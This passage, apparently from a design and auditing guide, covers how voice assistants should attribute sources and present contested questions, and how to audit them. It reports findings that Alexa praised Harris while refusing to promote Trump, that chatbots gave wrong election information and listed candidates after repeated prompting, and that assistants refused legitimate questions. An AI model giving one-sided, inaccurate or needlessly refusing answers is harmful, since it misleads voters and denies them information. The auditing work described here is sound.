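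In 7.7% of the audited answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, though other links might follow at the end. If a voice assistant read one of these answers aloud without the links, the listener would hear only one source, a political group whose name sounds like a newspaper's.

### One answer with three kinds of attribution

Suppose someone asks whether people work less when they receive a basic income. The assistant finds a report by the Fair Income Alliance, a campaign group invented for this example, and answers with the report's main finding in one sentence. The table shows that answer without a source, then three ways to attribute it.

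| Attribution | Spoken answer | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "People in basic income trials worked about as much as before." | 11 | 4 |
| Vague formula | "According to recent media reports, people in basic income trials worked about as much as before." | 16 | 6 |
| Named outlet | "According to the Fair Income Alliance, people in basic income trials worked about as much as before." | 17 | 7 |
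| Named outlet and its stake | "According to the Fair Income Alliance, which campaigns for basic income, people in basic income trials worked about as much as before." | 22 | 9 |

Replacing the vague phrase with a name adds one word. Mentioning the source's stake in the question adds five more, which take two seconds to say, and changes what the listener can reasonably conclude. The finding may still be right, since campaign groups often report trials accurately, but the listener now knows that the group had a reason to choose the most favourable trials.

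Journalists already disclose potential conflicts of interest in print. The Washington Post told readers of its Alexa report that Amazon's founder owns the newspaper, and Full Fact disclosed that Google had given it money. If Alexa used a Post article to answer a question about Amazon, it could add the four words "which Amazon's founder owns", and most listeners would want to hear them.

The hard part is deciding how to describe thousands of outlets. Calling a source "unreliable" or "extreme" is a judgment, and the people it offends will dispute it. Facts about who owns a source, who funds it and what it campaigns for are easier to defend. The assistant also has to treat sources evenly. If it calls One Nation Republican-aligned, it should be just as plain about the group behind the rival Alaska site. When nobody knows these facts, as with the Kalamazoo Beacon, the honest description is "a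 website whose owners are unknown", which is also a good reason to use another source.

Designers can check a source by first writing a full description of it, even if the assistant will not read it out. If most listeners would dismiss the answer after hearing that description, finding a better source matters more than rewording the label.

### Finding a better source

For questions about how to vote, the official election website is clearly the better source. States United examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections in six American states, from the autumn of 2025 and the following winter. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its responses and Google's AI in 55.6%. Wikipedia accounted for more than 12% of all links cited in 2026 and was the main source for questions about candidates. Wikipedia is a reasonable source on a candidate's career, but voters who need a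 registration deadline should hear it from the office that sets it.

A list of approved outlets would have kept Rumble and the Kalamazoo Beacon out of an answer. Search Engine Land suggested something similar in 2017, but pointed out that Slate would pass most such checks, yet Google's answer to whether Trump was paranoid came from a Slate opinion piece that called him mentally ill without a medical diagnosis. Approval therefore has to extend to the article, which requires software that can tell a news report from a column and a claim from a verdict.

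Approved lists also shut out small publishers, some of which know a subject better than any national newspaper. The Juneau Independent, which worked out who was behind the Alaska sites, might not have been on such a list. A sensible compromise is to search widely for facts but require more of a source when it will be the only one the listener hears. For a contested question, the publisher should be known, the article should support the exact sentence spoken, and the assistant should have time to disclose any obvious stake the source has in the outcome.

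## Presenting several positions to a listener

A listener has to remember one side of an argument while hearing the other, with no text to look back at. The answer's length, the order of the positions and the tone of voice could each favour one side, even when the answer includes both.

### What fits into thirty seconds

At 150 words a minute, a voice assistant speaks 75 words in 30 seconds. It needs about ten words to say that the question is disputed and about ten more to offer to continue. If the remaining 55 words cover two positions, each gets about 27 words, enough for a reason and a brief piece of evidence. If they cover four, each gets about 14, enough for one short sentence without a source.

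Longer answers are hard to attend to for long. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) cites research that put the best length for listening materials at 30 seconds to two minutes, after which people lose full concentration. The paper suggests that the limit is probably much shorter for voice assistants, whose users may be walking around or distracted. It also reports that some people benefit less from hearing a passage again than from rereading it. Offering to repeat an answer is therefore a poor substitute for providing a transcript.

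Listening makes information harder to judge, but people can still do it. In *Vocal Access to a Newspaper Archive*, an early experiment on searching news by telephone, people judged which articles were relevant from short descriptions. They were faster and more accurate when they read the descriptions on a screen, but precision (the share of the articles they chose that were relevant) was only about 5% lower when they heard them in a computer voice.

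The best length also depends on the question. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a 2015 experiment in which Johanne Trippas and colleagues compared the summary lengths people preferred in text and in speech. Readers preferred longer summaries, while listeners preferred shorter ones for single-facet queries but had no clear preference for multi-facet queries, which are more like contested questions.

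Developers also have their own reasons to keep answers short. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, grades each reply on whether it is brief, "typically 2-4 sentences", and whether every detail is necessary. Its instructions exempt essential details, such as confirmation codes and ticket numbers, from any length penalty. They do not mention opposing views, so a developer who tunes an assistant to score well could end up cutting the second position from an answer. A benchmark that covers contested questions should extend the exemption to opposing views.

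### Order and exposure

A spoken answer that includes both sides can still bias listeners in two ways. An order effect is a change in judgement caused by which position people hear first or last. An exposure effect is a change caused by hearing more of one side than the other. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues proposed an experiment to measure both effects, using four spoken results. They planned to recruit 400 people and vary the order of the passages for and against a topic and the balance between them. They preregistered the study in 2024 but do not appear to have published any results.

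Ji and colleagues, from the same research group, propose using body sensors to study how people take in spoken arguments, since eye-tracking and click records require a screen. In a trial, seven people listened to search results lasting about a minute while wearing an EEG headset, which records electrical activity in the brain. The recordings differed between an easy topic and a hard one. The trial did not test bias, and seven people are too few to show much about listeners in general.

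No one has directly measured how much the order of two positions matters in a 30-second spoken answer. The completed studies of spoken search mostly address other questions. *Spoken conversational search* (2025) examines how clarifications from the system affect users' experience. The podcast experiment by Wang and colleagues varied whether people listened or read first, not which side they heard first.

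Indirect evidence gives some reason for concern. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues cite earlier work in which listeners paid most attention to the first and last responses. Ji and colleagues cite a study in which people began to judge a speaker at the start of an utterance, and this could influence their final decision. With two positions, one comes first and the other last, so these advantages may partly cancel out. A third position in the middle would get neither. On abortion, the middle position might well be that it should be legal only in some circumstances, a view many people hold.

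### Whether people notice a one-sided answer

If listeners could easily tell when an answer was one-sided, they could ask for other viewpoints. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell, using written answers. Each of 27 American crowd workers read answers to ten questions, such as whether social security can be fixed and how the Watergate scandal affected Richard Nixon's legacy. Each answer had three versions: one covered several viewpoints equally, one mentioned several but developed only one, and one gave a single viewpoint. Participants saw one version per question and rated its diversity and balance.

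The ratings generally matched the versions. The effect was medium-sized for diversity and small for balance, and people who knew the topic did no better than others. In a separate study, 96 workers read answers that sometimes contained factual errors or lacked a valid source. One answer recommended a region of Spain for Malbec wine, which the region does not produce. These flaws hardly affected the ratings. The paper concludes that people could not recognise the errors, although one of its tests shows that errors slightly lowered perceived correctness (p = 0.014).

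These results seem more encouraging than those from Epstein's Alexa simulator, where only seven of 142 people reported bias after one slanted answer. But the crowd workers knew to look for balance because they had to rate it after every answer, whereas nothing prompted people in the simulator study to think about bias. People may be able to judge balance when asked, yet rarely think about it on their own. Łajewska and colleagues also tested reading, which lets people check whether a second viewpoint got more than a passing mention.

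Their balanced answer about Nixon is 71 words long and would take about 28 seconds to say. An answer can therefore be balanced enough for people to notice and still be short enough to say aloud.

People were also more satisfied with answers they considered balanced (a correlation of 0.79). Each person gave both ratings at once, so some may have called an answer balanced because they liked it. However, satisfaction also differed between the three versions, which the researchers had assigned, so people probably liked the balance itself.

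### When listeners prefer one source

A small study from Delft University of Technology, *Presenting Web Search Results over a Speech-Only Channel with Minimal Cognitive Load* (Versteeg and Hauff, 2020), seems to support the opposite conclusion. Participants compared three versions of a voice assistant. One gave a short answer from a single source, another used a single source in a question-and-answer style, and the third combined several sources. Participants first heard prepared answers about the Hubble telescope or tunnel disasters, then answers to their own questions. They did each task twice, the second time while clicking on a red dot whenever it appeared, to simulate distraction. Of the 40 recruits, 21 provided usable data.

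Versteeg and Hauff conclude that listeners preferred a single source in every case. They print all the individual ratings, which give these averages out of 100:

| Task | One source | One source, question-and-answer | Several sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared answers | 66.5 | 69.1 | 52.2 |
| Prepared answers, with distraction | 67.2 | 61.3 | 49.5 |
| Own questions | 36.9 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Own questions, with distraction | 42.0 | 37.4 | 25.3 |

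When participants asked their own questions without distraction, the answers from several sources did slightly better than the question-and-answer version. In the first task, seven of the 21 participants gave the answers from several sources their highest rating. All three versions scored far worse on participants' own questions than on prepared topics, which suggests that answer quality mattered more than the number of sources.

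Length is the most likely reason for the overall preference. The answers from several sources averaged 1,091 characters, or more than a minute of speech, while the short answers from one source averaged 218, or about 15 seconds. Shorter answers from several sources seemed unpopular too, but there were only five of them.

The study also counted sources rather than positions, although one encyclopedia article can explain both sides of a dispute while five newspaper columns all argue the same side. It did not compare a short balanced answer with an equally short one-sided answer, and the prepared topics were factual. The results are therefore a good reason to keep answers short but a weak reason to leave out a position. Versteeg and Hauff suggest falling back on several sources for "tricky" topics.

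Listeners' preferences will still sometimes conflict with balance. A listener may want only the side they agree with, or may interrupt as soon as they hear the other one. In that case, designers should cut detail before they cut a position. They can let users choose a shorter answer or a slower voice, but the assistant should not gradually come to treat a saved preference for short answers as a preference for one side. Training on users' ratings carries a similar risk. If users rate long answers badly and the balanced answers are the long ones, the assistant could learn to avoid balance when users were objecting to length.

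### Five formats

An assistant has at least five ways to handle more than one position.

| Format | Example | Time | Benefit | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that the matter is disputed | "Economists disagree about its effects, and people disagree about what's fair." | 4 seconds | Even someone who leaves early knows there is a dispute | The listener learns no reasons and may think any view is as good as another |
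| Give two positions with reasons | "Supporters say it would cut poverty and that everyone deserves a secure minimum. Opponents say it would raise taxes and that income should depend on work." | 10 seconds | The listener can compare reasons | The listener leaves after the first position, or never hears a third |
| Ask a clarifying question | "Do you mean its effect on work, its cost or its fairness?" | 5 seconds, plus the reply | The answer can cover one aspect properly | The listener picks the aspect that suits their view, or gives up |
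| Offer to continue | "Would you like more on work, cost or fairness?" | 4 seconds | Only people who want detail spend time on it | Most people may decline, and the wording steers those who accept |
| Move to a screen | "I've put both sides in your app." | 3 seconds | The listener can reread and compare | It does nothing for a driver, and many others will never look |

The formats work best together. Suppose that 30 of every 100 listeners stop paying attention after the first position. If supporters of basic income always come first, those 30 people hear only the case in favour. If the order is random, about 15 hear only the case in favour and about 15 only the case against, so all 30 still miss one side. An opening sentence saying that the matter is disputed takes four seconds, and all of them would hear it.

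Lang (2018), in *Argument Search with Voice Assistants*, shows how a longer exchange can work. Eighteen people asked "Alexa" for arguments on subjects such as electric cars, school uniforms and zoos. The voice belonged to a person in another room who followed a script. In the basic version, the agent said how many arguments it had on each side and asked which side the user wanted first. It then read up to three arguments at a time, and offered the other side when it ran out of arguments for one.

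Lang reports in the slides for the thesis that users asked for supporting arguments 126 times and opposing ones 62 times, but the agent read out supporting arguments 204 times and opposing ones 160 times. People thus heard a much more balanced mix than they asked for, probably because the agent kept offering the other side. The two-to-one ratio in requests may exaggerate how one-sided people usually are, since half of the tasks asked them to convince a friend.

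The exchanges took three to five minutes on average, far longer than most people would spend on a casual question. Participants had trouble remembering the arguments and keeping track of the overall picture. In another version, the agent first asked which categories interested them, such as economy or culture. Participants rated this version slightly higher in every respect, though it took 41 to 98 seconds longer and some felt limited by it.

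An offer to continue also influences what people ask next. *Guiding Oral Conversations* (Gohsen, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 965 people heard short audio passages and typed the first question that came to mind. In one scenario, participants were learning the arguments for and against basic income before a political decision. When the recorded voice ended by asking what else they wanted to know about a particular subject, 50% of their questions were about it. With subtler cues, such as repeating the subject, pausing around it or adding an echo, the share was between 22% and 33%.

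Participants had to ask something, so the experiment does not show how many people would ask for more if they were free to stop. But it shows that "Would you like to hear about the cost?" is not a neutral offer, because cost is mainly an argument against basic income. A voice assistant should offer subjects that matter to both sides, or both sides' views on one subject.

The offer also needs to be short. *Follow-on Question Suggestion via Voice Hints for Voice Assistants* (2023) found that simply stringing suggested questions together makes a poor spoken hint. A listener can take in "work, cost or fairness" more easily than three complete questions.

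In a longer conversation, the assistant can keep count of the arguments the listener has heard on each side. *Self-imposed Filter Bubble Model for Argumentative Dialogues* (Aicher, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this. The system's measure of open-mindedness rises when people hear a balanced set of arguments or explore arguments against their own view. It shows on a screen how many arguments remain, so users who skip some know they are doing so. A smart speaker would have to say this aloud, for example "I have two more on each side."

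Aicher and colleagues also cite researchers who warn that too many counter-arguments can annoy or confuse people. If a listener declines to hear the other side, the assistant should not keep offering it.

### Order, length, confidence and tone

Since nobody knows how large the order effect is in short spoken answers, the safest choice is to randomise which position comes first. This stops a small advantage for the first position from pushing millions of listeners the same way, although it does not make any one answer neutral. The assistant should choose the order separately for each listener and keep it if that person asks for a repeat, because a reshuffled answer is harder to follow.

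In *Conversational Search*, a working group on argumentation argues that a system that must choose what to present first should explain its choices. A voice assistant could say "I've put these in random order", which takes just over two seconds. This is probably worth saying only when someone asks, since it takes time away from the arguments.

Giving each side the same number of words is a useful check, but an answer can pass it and still be unfair, for example by giving one side a trial result and the other a vague worry. Ji and colleagues point out that experiments need to control the subtopics of arguments as well as their side, and the same applies to answers. If the case for a policy includes a prediction about poverty and a principle about what people deserve, the case against it should also include a prediction and a principle. Equal length is appropriate when the dispute is about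 values or experts are evenly divided, but not when a small minority disputes a well-supported fact.

Verbs can make one side sound more certain. "Basic income reduces poverty, but critics worry about the cost" presents one side's claim as a fact and the other's as a feeling. Writers can test a sentence by swapping the sides: "Basic income costs too much, but supporters hope it reduces poverty." If the swapped version sounds slanted, the original is slanted too. Using "say" for both sides avoids the problem.

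The way an assistant's voice sounds can undo careful wording. Ji and colleagues cite research in which listeners quickly turned their attention to a confident voice, while a doubtful one took extra mental effort to interpret. In another study they cite, people were less likely to use an agent's information in a decision as the pitch of its voice rose. An assistant should therefore read both positions at the same pitch and pace, with similar emphasis. Designers need to listen to the finished audio, because speech software may add a rising or hesitant tone that the text doesn't call for.

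Ji and colleagues suggest slowing speech for controversial opinions so that people have time to think. This is plausible but untested. Slowing from 150 to 120 words a minute lengthens a 75-word answer from 30 seconds to about 38. A short pause between the positions adds less time and also marks where one side ends. Different voices for the two sides would mark the change more clearly, but listeners may find one voice more persuasive than the other, so an assistant that uses them should randomise which voice gets which side.

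### An example on universal basic income

Someone asks a smart speaker, "Is universal basic income good for society?" A fair answer should meet six criteria:

1. It says early on that the question is disputed.
2. Each side gets the same kinds of reasons, at about the same length.
3. The wording is equally confident about both sides.
4. Findings come with a named source.
5. No single reply lasts longer than 30 seconds.
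6. The listener can continue without the assistant steering them to one side.

The seven-second reply described earlier is a poor answer: "Universal basic income can reduce poverty and give people more security, though critics worry about the cost." Nothing in it is false, but it gives the case in favour 11 words and two benefits, and the case against six words and one worry. The listener also doesn't hear about critics until the second half of the sentence.

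A better answer takes 28 seconds: "Economists disagree about its effects, and people disagree about what's fair. Supporters say it would cut poverty and that everyone deserves a secure minimum. Opponents say it would raise taxes and that income should depend on work. Trials found different effects on work. Finland's benefits agency found people worked slightly more, while the American group OpenResearch found they worked slightly less. Would you like more on work, cost or fairness?"

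Each side gets 13 words, containing one prediction and one principle. The assistant can swap the two sentences at random without changing anything else. Citing both trials matters because either one alone would have favoured a side. In Finland, unemployed people who received a basic income spent about six more days in work over a year than a comparison group. In the United States, people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month worked 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50.

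The answer still omits the fact that neither trial paid a whole population, and it leaves out people who support a smaller payment or one limited to those on low incomes. Its seven parts may also be too many for someone to follow while cooking.

Spreading the material over three turns makes each reply easier to follow. The assistant first says, "Economists disagree about its effects, and people disagree about what's fair. Supporters say it would cut poverty. Opponents say it would raise taxes. Shall I start with work, cost or fairness?" This takes 12 seconds, and a listener who leaves then has heard a reason from each side.

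Suppose the listener chooses work. The assistant replies, "Trials have had mixed results. Finland's benefits agency found people were employed for about six more days over a year. The American group OpenResearch found people worked just over an hour less a week. Neither trial paid everyone, so a national scheme could differ. Would you like both sides on fairness?" This reply takes 20 seconds and includes the limitation that the single answer left out.

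If the listener says yes, the assistant can finish in 18 seconds: "Supporters say everyone deserves a secure minimum, including people who care for relatives unpaid. Opponents say people who can work should, and help should go to the neediest. Facts about the trials won't settle that choice. I've saved both trial reports in your app." Listeners can check the figures in the app, but the spoken answer does not depend on it.

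| Criterion | Poor answer | 28-second answer | Three-turn dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says early that the question is disputed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Similar reasons and length | No, 11 words against 6 | Yes, 13 words each | Yes, 6 words each at first, then 14 each on fairness |
| Equal confidence | No, "can reduce" against "worry" | Yes | Yes |
| Sources for findings | None | Both trials | Both trials, with reports saved |
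| No reply over 30 seconds | Yes, 7 seconds | Yes, 28 seconds | Yes, 12, 20 and 18 seconds |
| Neutral way to continue | None | Yes | Yes |

The poor answer meets only the length criterion, yet it would easily pass the brevity test in *EVA-Bench*. The 28-second answer exceeds that test's usual range of two to four sentences, while two of the three replies in the dialogue stay within it.

The dialogue takes 50 seconds of speech and requires the listener to reply twice, so it suits someone who has time to talk. The 28-second answer is better for a person who rarely asks follow-up questions, because it gives the reasons and the evidence without needing a reply.

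## Auditing an assistant already in use

A design team can approve a fair 28-second answer on basic income without knowing what people hear at home, because the reply may change with the wording of the question, the device, the date and the version of the model. In an audit, auditors ask the assistant a fixed set of questions under known conditions, then score the answers against criteria they wrote beforehand.

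### The steps of an audit

Auditors start by collecting real questions from users. Sources include search engines' autocomplete suggestions, lists of trending topics, a news site's search box and the company's own logs. All of these except the logs come from typed searches, so it helps to show volunteers a subject and have them ask about it aloud.

How auditors sample the questions determines what the result means. If popular questions appear more often in the sample, the failure rate estimates how often users hear a bad answer. If every subject gets the same number of questions, the audit covers rare questions better but no longer describes typical use.

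Each question then needs variants, including paraphrases and mirrored pairs. The questions in a mirrored pair differ only in the side they take, as in "Why is basic income a good idea?" and "Why is basic income a bad idea?"

Auditors ask all the variants of each question aloud on a speaker without a screen, a smart display and a phone, because an assistant may say less when it can show the rest. They repeat the questions on several dates, use fresh accounts with default settings, and include people with different accents. They record and transcribe the audio, and save any log the app shows of the words it recognised, so that they can tell when a bad answer came from a misheard question.

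Finally, two people score each answer separately:

| Measure | What the rater records | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Whether the assistant understood the question | It explains the basic rate of income tax |
| Accuracy | Whether each factual statement was right on that date | It says Finland's trial paid the whole population |
| Attribution | Whether it names a source, and whether the source supports the sentence | It credits a campaign group's finding to "recent media reports" |
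| Range of positions | Which positions it gives, with how many reasons for each | It gives two benefits and no objection |
| Equal treatment | How the replies to a mirrored pair differ | It gives reasons in favour but declines to give any against |

The toolkit published with the 2025 BBC/EBU study of news answers suggests further errors to look for, including an over-confident tone, refusals to answer legitimate questions, and answers that change too much with the wording of the question.

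Raters should first read the transcripts without knowing which assistant gave each answer, then listen to the answers for tone. When they rate the range of positions, it helps if the two raters disagree about the issue itself, since each is more likely to notice when their own side's best argument is missing.

Simple agreement between raters can be misleading. Suppose two raters each fail 20 of 200 answers, but only ten of those answers are failed by both. They agree on 180 answers, or 90%, but they would be expected to agree on 82% if each had failed 10% at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These raters need clearer instructions before anyone relies on their failure rate.

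### An audit of Alexa's news answers

Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021) followed most of these steps in *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*. They put 1,112 spoken questions to an Amazon Echo Plus speaker between 28 October and 11 November 2019.

To find natural wordings, the researchers showed 144 trending topics to 111 crowd workers, who supplied 2,160 ways of asking Alexa about them. The researchers chose four common wordings that would fit any topic: "What happened", "What is going on", "Can you tell me about" and "What is new". Each day they used all four to ask about each of Google's top 20 trending searches in the United States. They added prepositions by hand, because Alexa often failed on sentences such as "What is going on Indiana?"

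Alexa had no interface for text input, so the researchers asked the questions with a synthetic voice from Amazon and transcribed the replies with Amazon's software. They kept the speaker in a quiet room, on its factory settings. They asked the questions in random order, a minute apart, to make Alexa less likely to adapt its answers to earlier questions.

They also tested their own equipment by turning the names of the 144 topics into speech and back into text. Only 77.1% came back unchanged. Most failures involved slang or nicknames. For example, the rapper Yung Miami became "Young Miami". Crowd workers judged that the synthetic voice had pronounced even these names mostly correctly, which suggests that transcription was the main problem. An auditor should therefore listen to the recording before failing an answer because of a strange word in the transcript.

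| Result | Answers | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa responded | 1,024 | 92.1% |
| It understood the topic | 777 | 69.9% |
| The answer was relevant | 556 | 50.0% |
| Relevant and accurate | 553 | 49.7% |
| Relevant and up to date | 522 | 46.9% |

Alexa was accurate in over 99% of its relevant answers, but it gave a relevant answer to only half of the questions. A company could truthfully advertise the first figure alone, so an audit should always state the denominator of each percentage.

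An audit's results depend as much on its definitions. In a 2020 version of the work, *Alexa, what is going on with the impeachment?*, Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos counted 717 of the 1,024 responses as relevant, or 70%. The 2021 paper used the same recordings but counted 556, or 54%, apparently because it considered only responses to questions that Alexa had understood.

The wording of a question greatly affected whether Alexa gave a relevant answer. When Alexa understood the topic, 80.1% of its answers to questions beginning "Can you tell me about" were relevant, compared with 61.5% for "What is new". Alexa answered "What is new with the impeachment?" with news of officials due to testify about President Trump, but answered "What is going on with the impeachment?" with a Wikipedia passage about demands for impeachment since George Washington's time.

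The most worrying finding concerns where the information came from. The researchers could not identify a source for 60.4% of the responses. Wikipedia supplied 18.6%, and news organisations just 1.4%, all from Reuters or The Washington Post. Another 14.6% were apologies for finding nothing. Excluding the apologies, about 71% of the answers had no known source. The two versions of the paper disagree on whether these percentages cover all responses or only those that Alexa understood, but most had no identifiable source either way. The missing sources also limited the audit, because nobody can assess the reliability of a source that Alexa doesn't name.

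Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos suggest that users could ask, "Alexa, how do you know that?" Auditors could ask this after every answer and score the reply.

The audit's method needs some additions for contested questions. One author scored the answers and then discussed them with the other, so we don't know how closely two independent raters would agree. The audit used a single synthetic voice, which kept conditions constant but could not show whether people with other accents get worse answers. Most importantly, it did not measure the range of positions in each answer, so an accurate, current answer that gave only one side of a dispute would have passed every test.

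### Mirrored questions about Trump and Harris

Auditors can detect unequal treatment by asking an assistant two questions that differ by one word. In 2024, Alexa refused to promote Donald Trump when asked "Why should I vote for Trump?" but praised Kamala Harris when asked "Why should I vote for Harris?" The problem is apparent only when the two answers are compared, because on its own the refusal sounds like a cautious policy and the praise sounds like a reply to someone who asked for it.

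Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* cites an explanation from an unnamed source familiar with Amazon's briefing of congressional staff. Amazon employees had written fixed refusals for questions about Trump and Joe Biden, but not for questions about Harris, because few people were asking about her. In the 43 days after she entered the race, users asked Alexa 14,000 times for reasons to vote for Trump and 225 times for reasons to vote for Harris.

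These figures show why auditors should write mirrored pairs instead of relying on a sample of popular questions. A random sample of 100 of these requests would include one or two about Harris, and there is about a one in five chance that it would include none. An auditor who asks a mirrored pair finds the fault on the second question.

The AI Incident Database reproduces a report that traced Alexa's answers about Harris to Info LLM, software Amazon had added the year before to make the assistant more accurate. According to company documents, Alexa at first made fewer errors on political questions after the change. An audit that tracked only average accuracy would have recorded an improvement.

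VERIFY, a fact-checking service, tested several Echo devices on 6 September, after Amazon's fix, and Alexa gave both questions the same refusal. Identical refusals pass a test of equal treatment but give the voter no information, so auditors need to score helpfulness separately. They should also retest with new wordings, because Alexa again made errors with fact-checks when Full Fact asked different questions.

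The case also supports testing more than one device and asking each question more than once. Fox Business reported that some of Alexa's replies varied with the model of speaker. In its original report, *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers*, two attempts at the Trump question produced differently worded refusals. The variation was harmless here, but with a less consistent assistant, asking each question only once could suggest a false difference or hide a real one.

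A difference between the two replies in a pair does not prove bias. If only one candidate has published a housing plan, an honest answer about that candidate's housing policy will be longer. For settled questions, the two replies should agree on the facts instead of being equally favourable. An assistant that says yes to both "Are vaccines safe?" and "Are vaccines dangerous?" fails even though it treats the questions alike.

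### Working out the margin of error

Suppose 20 of 200 answers fail. The failure rate *p* is 10%, and the usual 95% margin of error for *n* independent answers is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.042

The margin is therefore about 4 points either way, so the true rate is probably between about 6% and 14%. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers, so 800 would bring it to about 2 points. If none of 200 independent answers fails, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

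The calculation treats each answer as separate evidence. This is reasonable for 200 different questions drawn at random, but not for ten questions that auditors ask 20 times each. One question answered from a bad source could fail every time and produce all 20 failures. An auditor who chose ten other questions might find no failures, or 40. Paraphrases cause the same problem, because different wordings often lead the assistant to the same document.

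If auditors get *m* answers to each question, and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same question, then *n* answers are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. When *r* is 0, repeated answers are as informative as new questions. When *r* is 1, they add nothing. For 200 answers with a 10% failure rate:

| Design | Correlation *r* | Equivalent independent answers | Margin of error |
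|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, once each | n/a | 200 | 4.2 points |
| 50 questions, four times each | 0.5 | 80 | 6.6 points |
| 50 questions, four times each | 1 | 50 | 8.3 points |
| 10 questions, 20 times each | 0.5 | 19 | 13.5 points |

The last margin is only rough, because the formula works badly with so few questions. New questions are therefore a better use of time than repeats for estimating an overall failure rate. Repeats are still useful for checking whether a fault appears every time or once in ten attempts, and paraphrases for finding which wordings trigger it.

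In the 2021 paper on the Alexa audit, 41.0% of 166 responses about hard news, such as politics and disasters, were relevant, compared with 56.9% of 858 responses about soft news, such as sport and celebrities. If every response counts separately, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. But each topic supplied up to four responses. If all four always succeeded or failed together, there would be only about 42 separate results for hard news, and the gap would be just small enough for chance to explain. The strength of the evidence lies between these two cases, because wording clearly changed some of the results.

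The useful evidence from mirrored pairs comes from those that differ. If 100 pairs produce 80 ties and 20 differences, and 15 of the 20 favour one side, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A split of 13 to 7 is weak evidence of a slant, because one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

### Early audits of health answers

Health researchers were testing voice assistants before the Alexa news audit. Stanford HAI's *Are Voice Assistants a Reliable Source of Health Information?* (2021) describes an early study in which researchers told four phone assistants things such as "I am depressed". Some offered a helpline or another suitable service, while others did not recognise the problem. In a later study, Siri and Google Assistant generally understood questions about vaccine safety and linked to authoritative sources, but Alexa understood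 far fewer and drew on weaker sources.

Grace Hong and colleagues then tested advice on cancer screening. Five researchers asked four assistants whether they should be screened for 11 types of cancer. Alexa usually said it didn't know, and Siri tended to show web pages without answering aloud. Spoken answers gave an accurate starting age about 64% of the time on Google Assistant and 45% on Microsoft's Cortana. The web pages Google Assistant showed were about as accurate as its speech. Cortana's speech was less accurate than its web pages, so testing only the screen would have overstated the accuracy of its spoken answers.

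Hong acknowledges that experts disagree about when screening for some cancers should start. An audit that marks every answer against one guideline can therefore fail an assistant for following another respectable one. On such questions, raters need to agree beforehand on which answers they will accept.

The same group also had people across the United States ask their own assistants two questions about Covid vaccines, and received 500 reports. This method covers many accents, accounts and devices at little cost, but it depends on people accurately reporting what they heard.

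All of the assistants have since changed greatly or disappeared, so these percentages can't be used to predict how Alexa+ or Siri AI would answer today.

### News and election audits in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent audits have mostly tested assistants through text rather than speech. BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), cited earlier, found at least one significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers. The broadcasters' staff typed the same 30 questions in 14 languages, starting a new chat each time.

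One of its measures, whether an answer gave a non-expert enough context and relevant perspectives, comes close to measuring the range of positions. Journalists found significant problems of this kind in 14% of answers. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", but in only 9% of answers to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. A single average hides the worse results on contested questions.

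The design has some weaknesses. Each prompt asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would do. Staff also checked every significant problem that a journalist had marked, but this was better at removing false alarms than at finding problems the journalist had missed. All 2,709 answers were responses to the same 30 questions, so they are good evidence of how chatbots handled those questions but much weaker evidence of how they handle news questions in general.

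Audits like this take a long time, and their results go out of date quickly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the broadcasters' union was still relying on the 2025 figures in July 2026.

Error rates varied widely in tests before the November 2026 midterm elections. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports errors in 6.9% of Google AI's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in a first round of tests. In the second round, neither made a verifiable factual error, but many answers left out information voters needed. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports error rates of up to 48% in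 a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides.

These figures may be consistent with each other. An answer can contain no false statements and still omit a registration deadline, and a long voter guide has more room for errors than a short reply. An audit should therefore report false, outdated and incomplete answers separately.

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe the biggest of these projects in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. By late October the project had analysed 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 close races, using the exact wording of popular Google autocomplete searches. In an October sample of questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or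 outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings in NPR's story about voting advice.

The project also used another kind of mirrored pair, asking some questions in both English and Spanish. In Spanish, 32% of questions about voting led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An unmirrored part of the project tested common attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races, with no mention of a matching set for Republicans, so those questions cannot show whether the services treat the parties equally.

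McQue (2026) also reports, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that four of the five chatbots NPR tested listed candidates to vote for when pushed. A chatbot that declines the first request may comply with the third, so an audit should include follow-up questions.

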